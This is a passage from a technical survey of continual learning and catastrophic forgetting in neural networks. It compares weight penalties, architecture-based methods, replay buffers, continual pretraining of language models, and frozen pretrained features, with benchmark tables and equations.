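GEM gets closer than EWC because one stored example preserves the fact that A depends on the sum of the two weights, which the diagonal penalty discards. The gap was just as clear on 20 tasks of rotated digits. After one pass through each task, GEM reached 86% accuracy, slightly above the 83% of a network trained on the shuffled data, and its accuracy on old tasks rose by an average of 5 points as training went on. EWC reached 55%, hardly better than the 53% of plain training. On a test with 100 classes of colour photographs, GEM's accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored examples to 65.4% with 5,120.

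The projection may not be worth the trouble. Van de Ven and colleagues later tested a version that needs less computation because it checks each step against a single average gradient over the old examples. On the digit test in the class-incremental setting, it scored 65.1%, while simply mixing the same stored examples into the training data scored 88.8%.

### Giving each task its own weights

The most direct way to protect old weights is to stop changing them. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, start a new network, which they call a column, for every task and freeze all the earlier ones. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it and also from the corresponding layers of the older columns. With one older column, the rule is

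$$a_i=f\big(W_i\,a_{i-1}+U_i\,b_{i-1}\big)$$

Here $a_i$ contains the activations of layer $i$ in the new column, $b_{i-1}$ contains those of the layer below it in the old column, $W_i$ contains the new column's own weights, $U_i$ contains the weights of the connections from the old column, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each additional old column adds another term like the last one. Information flows only from old columns to new ones, so learning a new task cannot reduce performance on old tasks.

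New tasks can still benefit from earlier ones. On altered versions of the game Pong, a second column learned about twice as well as a network starting from scratch (209%, measured by average score over all of training). Ordinary fine-tuning reached 181% but lost the skill learned on the first game. Across a set of different Atari games, the two methods scored about the same, at 132% and 133%. However, the network grows with each task, since ten tasks need ten columns and the tenth needs connections from the other nine. Rusu and colleagues found that later columns used only a fraction of their added capacity, so much of this growth was wasted.

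Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, avoided most of that growth by fitting several tasks into one network. After training on the first task, PackNet sets the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights to zero, retrains the rest briefly to recover the lost accuracy, and freezes them. Training on the next task changes only the weights that were set to zero, but the network can still use the frozen ones. PackNet then repeats the pruning and freezing for each new task. A small table records which task first used each weight, so that the network can use the right weights for each task.

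They started with a network trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and then added the tasks of classifying birds, cars and flowers. The table shows error rates, so lower is better, and includes their own run of learning without forgetting.

| Error (%) | Learning without forgetting | PackNet, 75% pruned | A separate network per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39.2 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
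| Birds | 30.4 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| Cars | 23.0 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Flowers | 15.2 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

PackNet lost 2.5 points on ImageNet in the first round of pruning, and its ImageNet accuracy did not change after that. Storing all four tasks took 595 megabytes, against 2,173 for separate networks. But the free weights run out. If pruning frees 75% of the weights trained for each task, each task permanently uses a quarter of the weights that were still free, and after ten tasks about 6% of the network is left.

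Both methods also need a task label for each input, to choose the column or switch on the right weights. This is not a problem when the user supplies the label, as in an app with separate modes for birds and flowers. Without a label, neither method has a way to make that choice, so its perfect retention is of little use.

### Conflicting results

By 2018 these methods had produced good results, but mostly on small tests that their inventors had chosen. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2018) compared five mechanisms on MNIST, photographs of 200 bird species and 100 classes of sounds, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly equal. It used EWC to test weight penalties and PathNet to test the combination of several sub-networks. PathNet searches for a path through a fixed network for each task and then freezes that path. The other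 three methods were GeppNet, which retrains on stored data; a variant of GeppNet that adds a short-term memory, like the hippocampus in the two-system theory of the 1990s; and the Fixed Expansion Layer, which uses sparse patterns, a strategy that French had tried in 1991.

The first of three tests used a different permutation of the inputs for each task. In the second, a network that knew half the classes learned the rest one at a time. In the third, a network learned to classify birds and then sounds, or the reverse. The score is accuracy on everything learned so far, divided by the accuracy an ordinary network reaches when trained on all the data at once, and averaged over the sequence and the datasets.

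| Method | Permuted inputs | One new class at a time | Birds and sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| EWC | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| PathNet | 0.71 | cannot run | 0.67 |
| GeppNet | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| GeppNet with short-term memory | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Fixed Expansion Layer | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

No method did well on all three tests. GeppNet kept its old classes and learned new ones, but only by storing the entire training set, and it took 1,123 minutes to learn the birds, compared with 15 for the plain network. On permuted inputs, it remembered the first task but barely learned the others. PathNet could not take the second test because it must be told which task each input comes from. EWC was excellent on birds and sounds, possibly because the two rely on different features, but no better than plain training on the other two tests. Kemker and colleagues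 wrote that, despite popular claims, catastrophic forgetting was not solved, and they cited the EWC paper as the example of such claims.

Their result on permuted digits is hard to reconcile with the original one. EWC retained the first task barely better than a plain network, scoring 0.437 against 0.434. They did not use validation data from old tasks, which the original EWC experiments had used to help limit forgetting. Van de Ven and Tolias later used a much larger network and searched widely for the best $\lambda$, and EWC then reached 94.3% on ten permutations, compared with 78.5% for plain training. So EWC can work on this test, but it is sensitive to choices that are hard to make without access to the old data.

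### One test, three settings

Van de Ven and Tolias suspected that much of the disagreement in the field came from differences in what information the network had at test time. Zenke and colleagues had introduced split MNIST, the test with five pairs of digits, in the synaptic intelligence paper. They gave the network a separate pair of outputs for each task, so it never had to choose among all ten digits. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias ran the same sequence of digits in all three settings, with the same network for every method. The figures are average accuracies after training on the last pair, over 20 runs.

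| Method | Task-incremental (2 or 3?) | Domain-incremental (even or odd?) | Class-incremental (which digit?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6% | 71.5% | 23.9% |
| Replay of generated examples | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

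The weight penalties seemed to solve forgetting when the network was told the task (task-incremental learning), but they did not help when it had to identify the digit without being told the task (class-incremental learning). Poor tuning does not explain the failure, because van de Ven and Tolias searched a far wider range of penalty strengths than earlier studies. The wider search made EWC work well in the task-incremental setting, where others had reported that it did badly. EWC needs a $\lambda$ several orders of magnitude larger than usual there, because telling two digits apart is so easy that the gradients almost vanish after training, and the Fisher information vanishes with them. No value of $\lambda$ fixed the class-incremental results.

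The reason lies in the output layer. Suppose the network gives a picture of a 0 a score of 5 for "0" and a score of 0 for "1", and then trains on 8 and 9. Training can raise the scores for "8" and "9" to 10 on every picture just by changing the weights that lead into those two outputs. The earlier tasks never used these weights, so they have zero Fisher information and the penalty leaves them free to change. Even if no protected weight changes and "0" still scores higher than "1" for this picture, the network now answers 8 or 9. The new data contain no zeros, so training on them doesn't correct the error.

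EWC and synaptic intelligence did better on permuted MNIST. In the domain-incremental setting, where the network names the digit without knowing the permutation, they scored 94.3% and 95.3%, close to joint training at 97.6%. Unrelated inputs probably make it easier for each task to use its own early weights, which fits what Kirkpatrick and colleagues had seen inside their networks. EWC thus became known through one of the tests that suited it best. Even on these data, it fell to 25.0% when the network also had to identify the permutation.

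How the experimenter divides the data into tasks matters as well as the setting. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on one gradually changing stream of data and found that dividing the data into finer or coarser tasks changed the forgetting they measured.

The 2022 study by van de Ven and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 classes of colour photographs, learned ten at a time. With the task known, EWC reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for joint training. In the class-incremental setting, it reached 8.2%, compared with 7.7% for plain fine-tuning. Ten small separate networks with the same total number of weights scored 76.8% with the task known, so EWC gained nothing by sharing one network among the tasks. Separate networks also scored slightly higher than both weight penalties on the digits.

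Van de Ven and colleagues suggested that penalties fail in the class-incremental setting because preserving old knowledge gives the network no way to compare digits from different tasks, such as 1 and 2. That comparison must happen either during training, with old examples mixed in, or at test time, against a stored template for each class. On the digit test, every method that scored above 24% in that setting stored some old examples or trained a model to generate them.

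## 2017 to 2025: storing and replaying old data

The most direct way to use stored examples is to train on them again. This method was called rehearsal in the 1990s and is now called experience replay, a term from reinforcement learning.

1. Take the newest examples from the data stream.
2. Draw some old examples at random from a store, called the buffer.
3. Compute the loss on both groups and update the weights once to reduce the combined loss.
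4. Decide which of the new examples to put in the buffer.

The combined loss is $L_{\text{new}}+\alpha L_{\text{old}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much the replayed examples count. In the two-weight model, with task A's one example in the buffer, the loss is $w_1^2+\alpha(w_1+w_2-2)^2$. For any positive $\alpha$, this is zero only at (0, 2), which solves both tasks. Tuning EWC's $\lambda$ on the same problem only moved the error from one task to the other.

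Step 4 is harder than it looks, because nobody knows in advance how long the stream will be. The usual answer is reservoir sampling. The first $M$ examples fill the buffer's $M$ slots. When example number $t$ arrives, the procedure draws a random whole number from 1 to $t$. If the number is at most $M$, the new example replaces the one in that slot, and otherwise the procedure discards it. The new example therefore gets in with probability $M/t$. An older example held a slot with probability $M/(t-1)$ and loses it with probability $1/t$, so its chance of still being there is

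$$\frac{M}{t-1}\cdot\frac{t-1}{t}=\frac{M}{t}$$

Reservoir sampling gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer, and it works without information about where one task ends and the next begins. The drawback is that the buffer has roughly the same class proportions as the stream, so a class that makes up 1% of the stream gets about 1% of the slots.

Small pictures need little storage: a thousand colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels take about 3 megabytes. Computation is the larger burden. If a share $r$ of every batch is old data, each new example needs $1/(1-r)$ times as much computation, which is 1.33 times at 25% and twice as much at 50%. Smith, Valkov and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning* that a buffer of fixed size represents the past less well as tasks accumulate. A thousand slots hold 100 examples per task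 after ten tasks, but only ten per task after a hundred.

### Class means, stored outputs and generated examples

Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues addressed the output-layer problem in 2017 with iCaRL. Training on new classes inflates their scores, so iCaRL ignores those scores at test time. It averages the internal features of each class's stored examples and assigns a new picture to the class with the nearest average. It recomputes these averages from the stored examples as the features change. During training, an extra loss term keeps the network's outputs close to those of a copy saved at the end of the previous task.

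Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, removed the need for that copy. Their method, dark experience replay, stores each example $x$ with the scores $z$ that the network gave it at the time. It then minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\lVert z-h_\theta(x)\rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ are the scores the current network gives to the same example. Scores carry more information than a label, for example that a particular 2 looks rather like a 3. The method resembles learning without forgetting, but it compares outputs on real old examples and not on new ones. One weakness is that scores stored just after an abrupt change of task may be badly wrong, so a second version also trains on the true labels.

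The two versions achieved the best results in almost all of Buzzega and colleagues' tests. Plain replay also did well, consistently beating more elaborate methods published as improvements on it. Buzzega and colleagues had to leave out meta-experience replay, which adds a mechanism for aligning old and new gradients, because it needed about 300 hours on a test with ten classes of photographs, compared with 2.5 hours for their method.

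Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) replaced the buffer with a second network that generates imitations of the old data, a more realistic form of pseudorehearsal. The generator also has to learn new tasks without forgetting, so each new generator trains on a mixture of new examples and its predecessor's output. Replaying generated digits had worked well in van de Ven and Tolias's class-incremental test, but photographs are much harder to imitate. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) lists results for a test on ten classes of photographs, where generated replay reached 15.3% accuracy, against 15.0% for plain fine-tuning. Replaying 1,000 stored photographs reached 41.3%, and the photographs took up less than a tenth as much memory as the generator.

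### A baseline that starts again every time

GDumb stands for "Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner". The sampler divides the buffer equally among the classes seen so far. It stores a new example if its class is new or below quota, and if the buffer is full, it removes a random example from the largest class. The learner waits until someone asks for predictions, then trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone.

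Prabhu and colleagues ran this in ten set-ups from other papers, with the same training settings throughout. The table gives accuracy in six of them. "One pass" means a method may train on each example only once unless the example is in its buffer. The fourth and fifth rows give the average of the accuracies measured after each task, and the other rows give accuracy at the end of training.

| Test | Examples stored | Best rival | GDumb |
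|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, one pass | 500 | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Ten classes of photographs, one pass | 1,000 | 49.3% | 61.3% |
| The same, with blurred task borders | 500 | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| 100 classes, 50 first and then one at a time | 1,000 to 2,000 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| 100 classes in 20 tasks | 2,000 | 63.8% | 45.2% |
| 100 classes, task known, one pass | 1,105 | 68.5% | 60.3% |

The first three rows are embarrassing for the field. The rival methods had a buffer of the same size and also saw the whole stream, yet they did worse than GDumb, which trained a network from scratch on the buffer alone. GDumb also trained faster, taking 60 seconds in one comparison against 5,238 for GEM, despite running on a slower graphics card.

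Differences in training may explain part of the margin. GDumb trained on its buffer many times, with an image-mixing technique that improves accuracy on small datasets, while some rivals made a single pass. In the fifth row, where rivals could go through each task's full data repeatedly, GDumb lost badly to iCaRL, 24.1% to 42.9%. Its 2,000 stored pictures came to 20 per class, which is very little for training a network from scratch. So GDumb showed that many benchmarks, especially the one-pass ones, measured little beyond how well a method used its buffer, but it did not show that learning from the stream is useless.

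Some researchers objected that GDumb isn't a continual learner. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) points out that nothing carries over from one task to the next, which reduces the problem to choosing what to store. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) rejects it as a valid strategy because it has to retrain from scratch. Both descriptions are fair, but GDumb still outperformed other methods. *Rehearsal revealed* also suggests why retraining from scratch can work better than replay. Replay tends to keep the weights in the low-loss region that the network found for its first task, while a new network can find a solution that suits all the stored examples.

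### What optimal continual learning would require

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what a learner would need to never forget, whatever tasks came next. For each task, they considered the set of all weight settings that solve it well enough. After each task, an optimal learner must find weights that belong to the sets of all the tasks so far. In the two-weight model, this is the point where task A's line of solutions crosses task B's.

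Suppose a learner can solve task A with any weights on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, but after learning A it keeps only its current weights, (1, 1). If the next task requires $w_1=0$, the right answer is (0, 2), and if it requires $w_1=5$, the right answer is (5, −3). The learner can't reliably find either answer unless it has kept enough information to determine the whole line. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, in general, an optimal learner must be able to recover at least one representative of every group of equivalent solutions that earlier tasks still allow. They call this perfect memory.

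A learner can have perfect memory without keeping all the data. The full Fisher matrix and the weights (1, 1) contain no examples, but together they determine the same line as A's single example. For any linear model with squared error, a table of sums whose size depends only on the number of weights can exactly replace any number of examples. The theorem also assumes that future tasks are varied enough to single out any of the remaining solutions. If tasks resemble one another, as they often do in practice, a learner can manage with less than perfect memory.

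Their other theorem is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They illustrate this with a linear model that must keep its error on every example below a limit. The illustration is unconvincing, because those requirements are linear inequalities, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy them, or show that none exist, in polynomial time. NP-hardness is more plausible for neural networks, but fitting even a tiny network to one fixed dataset is also NP-hard in the worst case, and people train networks every day. We therefore learn little from the theorem about how difficult continual learning is compared with ordinary training.

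Knoblauch and colleagues think their results explain why replay had done better than weight penalties. Stored examples approximate the set of solutions that are still allowed, while a penalty assumes a shape for that set, and the shape is usually wrong. This fits the toy model, where the diagonal penalty failed for that reason. But their theorems don't cover a buffer of 500 pictures, which is far from perfect memory. Knoblauch and colleagues also leave open whether a fast method could guarantee a nearly optimal result.

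### Replay in language models

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers who gather new text can retrain from scratch on everything or continue training the existing model. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues tested the second option in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). They pretrained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, then trained it on 200 billion tokens of German.

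The amount of computation was fixed, so each replayed token replaced a new one. At 25% replay, the model trained on 150 billion tokens of German and 50 billion of the old text. The table shows the loss on text held back from training, where lower is better. Before the German training, the loss on the old text was 2.17.

| Share of old text in each batch | Loss on old text | Loss on German | Average |
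|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Joint training from scratch | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Replaying 1% old text prevented about half of the forgetting and barely reduced performance in German. With 25%, the model matched joint training on average, and the update took 200 billion tokens of training, compared with 500 billion for full retraining. When the new data were another English collection, they differed much less from the old data, and 5% was enough. A model with about 10 billion weights then reached an average loss of 1.89, compared with 1.87 for joint training.

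Those results also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Pretraining normally ends with small steps, a tenth of the maximum in these experiments. A model that continued with such small steps forgot the least but learned German the worst. Raising the rate back to its maximum and then gradually lowering it improved learning but increased forgetting, which replay reduced. The speed of the increase made little difference after early training. As an alternative, the researchers proposed keeping the rate high and constant across datasets and lowering it only when someone needs a finished model.

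The recipe worked poorly when Ibrahim and colleagues split the new English collection by source and trained on one source after another, and they advise mixing sources where possible. Developers have used similar recipes on larger models. Ibrahim and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which used 30% replay while training its V2 model on a further 6 trillion tokens. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its general language ability.

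Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, trained models with the widely used Llama design on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. They kept the replay buffer on disk, with no size limit. Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, they added replay on top of the new data, which required extra computation.

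They also found a cheap way to run meta-experience replay, the method that had taken 300 hours. Every 500 batches, the weights return most of the way to where they were 500 batches earlier and keep only a tenth of the change:

$$\theta_t\leftarrow\theta_{t-500}+0.1\,(\theta_t-\theta_{t-500})$$

This step, called Reptile, approximately favors updates whose gradients point the same way across batches. GEM is designed to do something similar, but Reptile adds almost no computation. The table gives losses for the largest model, which has about 6 billion weights.

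| Method | English, just after learning it | English, at the end | All three languages, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| Reptile only | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| 25% replay | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| 50% replay | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| 25% replay and Reptile | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 50% replay and Reptile | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.86 |

Replay did not reduce forgetting of English here, despite its advantage in the last column. The first two columns show that English loss rose by 0.10 both without replay and with 25% replay. Nearly all of the advantage on English was there before the model had seen any French. The buffer fills from the first step, so the replay models repeated some English while they were still learning it, and they did a third more computation. These differences seem too small to explain a fall from 1.90 to 1.20. Replay did reduce forgetting in a smaller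 model with about 1 billion weights, where English loss rose by 0.70 without replay and by 0.28 with 25% replay.

Abbes and colleagues also compared replay with using the same computation for a larger model. Adding 25% replay worked better than enlarging the model, but increasing replay from 25% to 50% worked less well than enlarging it. With five languages instead of three, most methods forgot more, though 50% replay with Reptile still worked well.

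### Where replay runs out

Replay needs old data, which sometimes can't be used. *FETCH* (2024), which describes a variant of GDumb that stores compressed data, lists licences and privacy as obstacles to keeping raw examples. Compression saves space but doesn't settle whether the data may be kept. Medical records, for example, may have to be deleted. In other cases the data were never available: a company that adapts a freely downloadable language model often has the model's weights but not its training text.

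Computation is the second limit. A learner that retrains on all its old data with every new task does 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of work over ten equal tasks, compared with 10 for one pass over each. Fixing the replay share at 25% avoids this growth, but each old task then gets a smaller part of it, 2.5% with ten old tasks and 0.25% with a hundred. Smith and colleagues tried to use a fixed share better by regularly testing a few examples from each old dataset and replaying more from those whose loss had risen most. On six sets of images in different styles, random replay cut a normalised forgetting score from 71% to 23%. Their method cut it to 13% in about the same training time as plain fine-tuning.

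Replay is weakest when very little can be stored. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MIITA*, limited each method's storage to 1% of the size of the training data, because developers often use small models where resources are scarce. This is much harsher than the 1% in Ibrahim and colleagues' table, where 1% of each batch was old text but could be drawn from the whole old dataset. The scores below are averages over 15 language tasks learned in sequence, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two sizes of the Qwen3 model. Plain fine-tuning here means LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. CT0 and FOREVER are replay methods, and FOREVER decides when to replay based on how much the model has been changing.

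| Method | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 31.2 | 34.2 |
| CT0 | 30.4 | 42.7 |
| FOREVER | 32.8 | 44.0 |
| MIITA | 40.6 | 48.2 |

On the smaller model, replay was hardly better than no protection, and CT0 was slightly worse. On the larger model, replay still helped a great deal, so its benefit depends on more than the buffer's size.

MIITA does not change the model's weights. For each training example, it computes the direction to shift the model's last internal state to make the correct answer more likely. It stores these directions and merges those that are nearly the same. When a question arrives, it looks up directions from similar examples and adds a weighted average of them to the internal state for that one answer. Merging by meaning would not have worked as well, because examples with similar wording often needed different corrections.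 The correlation between similarity in wording and similarity in correction was only 0.18.

The ranking changed as the allowance grew. Both replay methods improved substantially, and with unlimited storage FOREVER came out ahead of MIITA.

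## 2019 to 2024: pretraining, model size and what is really forgotten

Researchers tested most of the early remedies on small networks that started from random weights. By 2020, developers were instead pretraining one large network on a huge dataset and then fine-tuning it for each purpose. McRae and Hetherington had found in 1993 that pretraining nearly removed interference in tiny networks, and Ramasesh and colleagues tested whether something similar held for large ones.

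### Pretraining and size together

They used two common image-recognition designs, Vision Transformers with 5.7 to 86.7 million weights and ResNets with 14 to 63 million. They pretrained every network on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million labelled photographs in thousands of categories. They then fine-tuned each one on five classes of small photographs (airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer), and then on five more (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). Each of these two tasks had its own output layer, so this was the easy, task-incremental setting.

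A network can look stable just because it learned the second task badly, so they repeated the second stage with several step sizes and recorded the accuracy on both tasks throughout. This gave the best accuracy each network could keep on the old task at each level of accuracy on the new one.

The smallest Transformer lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first task, and the largest lost less than 0.5%. In earlier experiments on the same kind of split, an 18-layer ResNet had lost close to 40% with no protection against forgetting, 20% with EWC and 5% with replay. The largest Transformer also learned in a row ten tasks of ten classes each, and lost 1.8% per task on average with no protection.

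Larger networks are also more accurate, which alone might explain the result. So Ramasesh and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the pretrained ResNets early, so that their accuracy on the first task matched that of ResNets trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot far less. Among the networks trained from scratch, the larger ones forgot about as much as the smaller ones. The comparison is imperfect because training from scratch took 15,000 steps per task and fine-tuning took a few hundred.

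Like French in 1991, Ramasesh and colleagues point to overlap, though only as a partial explanation. They compared the features that a network computes for two classes, using a score that is zero when the two sets of features are at right angles. After training on the first task, the average score between classes from different tasks was 0.907 in a 101-layer ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained one. Larger pretrained networks had less overlap, but there was no clear trend with size in networks trained from scratch. A plausible reason is that extra units only help if training gives them something to distinguish. Sorting photographs into thousands of categories requires features that separate frogs from ships, while telling five classes apart doesn't.

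They also ran a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion weights, fine-tuning them on film reviews and then for much longer on Wikipedia. Again, the larger models reached a better trade-off between performance on the reviews and on Wikipedia.

All these results concern tasks learned after pretraining. Accuracy on the pretraining task fell much more. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-21k before and after fine-tuning on one other dataset.

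| Network | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on ten classes of objects | After fine-tuning on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ResNet | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| Largest ResNet | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| Smallest Transformer | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Largest Transformer | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |

Larger networks did better here too, but even the best one lost more than a third of its original accuracy after training on pictures of digits. So large pretrained networks barely forget over a short series of similar tasks, but they forget much more of what they learned in pretraining when the new data are very different.

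### Width without pretraining

Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, found that larger networks could forget less even without pretraining if they had more units per layer. On five tasks of rotated digits, widening a small network from 32 to 2,048 units per layer reduced average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 points. On 100 classes of photographs split into 20 tasks, making a network eight times as wide reduced forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points and raised average final accuracy from 47.1% to 59.7%. Adding layers didn't help. A network with 10 wide layers reached a final accuracy of 59.7%, while one with 28 narrow layers and about the same number of weights (3.6 million) reached 49.4%.

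They explain this with the angle between gradients. If a network takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the loss on task B, the loss on task A changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_A\approx-\eta\,\langle g_A,g_B\rangle$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two losses. This is zero when the gradients are at right angles. GEM enforces a similar condition by altering each step, whereas in wide networks the gradients came out closer to right angles without any intervention. Part of the reason may be simple geometry, since two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that wide networks had more near-zero entries in their gradients and that their weights moved less during training.

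Other results are hard to reconcile with this. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu varied the width of three kinds of image network trained from scratch, and forgetting hardly changed. They trained until the networks made no errors on the training data, while Mirzadeh and colleagues went through each task's data only five times, which probably matters. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that training to high accuracy increases forgetting because the network has more accuracy to lose. It also reports that the weights still moved a long way in networks wider than those used in practice. Width seems to help modestly when training is short, but the gain requires much larger networks. In the digit test, forgetting was still 27 points with 64 times as many units per layer.

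### Recovering an old task with a new last layer

A network can score poorly on an old task and still have the information needed to solve it. Suppose that one unit in the next-to-last layer responds to cats and another to dogs, and that later training swaps their roles. The last layer, called the readout, turns these features into answers. It still connects the first unit to the answer "cat", so the network now gets every cat and dog wrong. The internal representation is as useful as before, and only the readout needs repair.

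Linear probing measures how much a new readout could recover.

1. Freeze the network after it has trained on later tasks.
2. Throw away the readout for the old task and train a new one on the old task's data.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained in the same way just after the network learned the old task.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, applied this to a ResNet that learned two tasks of five classes. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 64%, but the probe's accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Probes on the earlier layers lost almost no accuracy. Davari and colleagues then ran a sequence of ten tasks with ten classes each, and the table gives accuracy on the first task.

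| Method | Just after learning it | At the end, original readout | At the end, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| The same, four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| Learning without forgetting | 82.1% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 20 examples per class | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Replay beats plain fine-tuning by 40 points on the usual measure, but by 11 with a new readout. The new readout also shows a benefit of width that barely appears on the usual measure, which may explain some of the disagreement about model size.

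A probe needs the old task's training data, which a continual learner is supposed to do without. Davari and colleagues therefore tried a repair that needs only five stored examples per class. They fine-tuned with a loss that pulls examples of the same class together, and used the stored examples only at the end, to classify by class averages as iCaRL does. Average accuracy over the ten tasks was 53.9%, against 35.5% for plain fine-tuning and 54.8% for replay, which trained on its five examples per class throughout.

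### Leaving the pretrained network alone

If a pretrained network already has good features and the readout is the fragile part, the simplest approach is to freeze the features and use a readout that cannot forget. Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, did this with a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. For each class $k$ with training images $C_k$, they computed the mean of the network's features $h(x)$,

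$$\mu_k=\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{x\in C_k}h(x)$$

and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean. Adding a class adds one vector and changes none of the others, so the order of the classes makes no difference.

They compared it with L2P, which also keeps the pretrained weights fixed but learns a pool of small vectors, called prompts, and feeds some of them into the Transformer along with the image. Every method in the table started from the same pretrained weights. L2P had no stored examples in this comparison.

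| Test | Frozen network, class means | L2P | Replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes of photographs, ten tasks | 83.7% | 83.8% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| 50 objects in changing surroundings | 83.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | not reported |
| Five different datasets in turn | 79.8% | 81.1% | 84.3% | 93.9% |
| 200 classes in styles such as cartoon and origami | 55.6% | 61.6% | 65.2% | 79.1% |

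Class means nearly matched or beat the other methods on the first two tests but did worse on the last two, which differ more from ordinary photographs. On the first test, EWC reached only 47.0% and learning without forgetting 60.7%.

In a further control, Janson and colleagues froze the same network and trained an ordinary linear output layer on one task after another. Final accuracy was 17.7%, compared with 83.7% for class means on the same features. Because the representation did not change, the whole gap came from how the output layer learned.

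Class means are a crude readout, though, because they ignore how features vary together. Features that are large for every class make all the means look alike. McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, correct for this while keeping the immunity to forgetting. Their method first multiplies the frozen features by a fixed random matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function, which produces a longer vector $h$ that contains combinations of the original features. It then keeps two running sums:

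$$G=\sum_n h_n h_n^\top,\qquad c_y=\sum_{n\,:\,\text{class }y}h_n$$

For a test image with features $h$, the score of class $y$ is $h^\top G^{-1}c_y$, which is the least-squares solution for a linear classifier. Both $G$ and $c_y$ are sums over the training images, so they don't depend on the order in which the images arrive. After the last task, the classifier is therefore the same as if all the data had arrived at once.

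On the test with 200 classes in different styles, the correction with $G$ raised accuracy on the training images from 64% to 75%, even without the random matrix. Across seven class-incremental tests, the full method made 20% to 62% fewer errors than earlier methods that used the same type of pretrained Transformer. McDonnell and colleagues also got good results by adapting the network to the first task only and then freezing it, so the approach is compatible with some feature learning.

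Most benchmarks introduce many classes at once, which hides a weakness of methods that keep learning inside the network. In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), Prabhu, who had led the GDumb study, and other colleagues started with two classes and added one at a time. Most of the prompt-tuning methods collapsed. Prompts tuned to tell two classes apart carry little information that helps with the hundredth. Methods that left the pretrained network untouched still did well. Among them was the researchers' own RanDumb, which puts a simple linear classifier on top of a fixed random transformation and came first or second on every dataset in that comparison.

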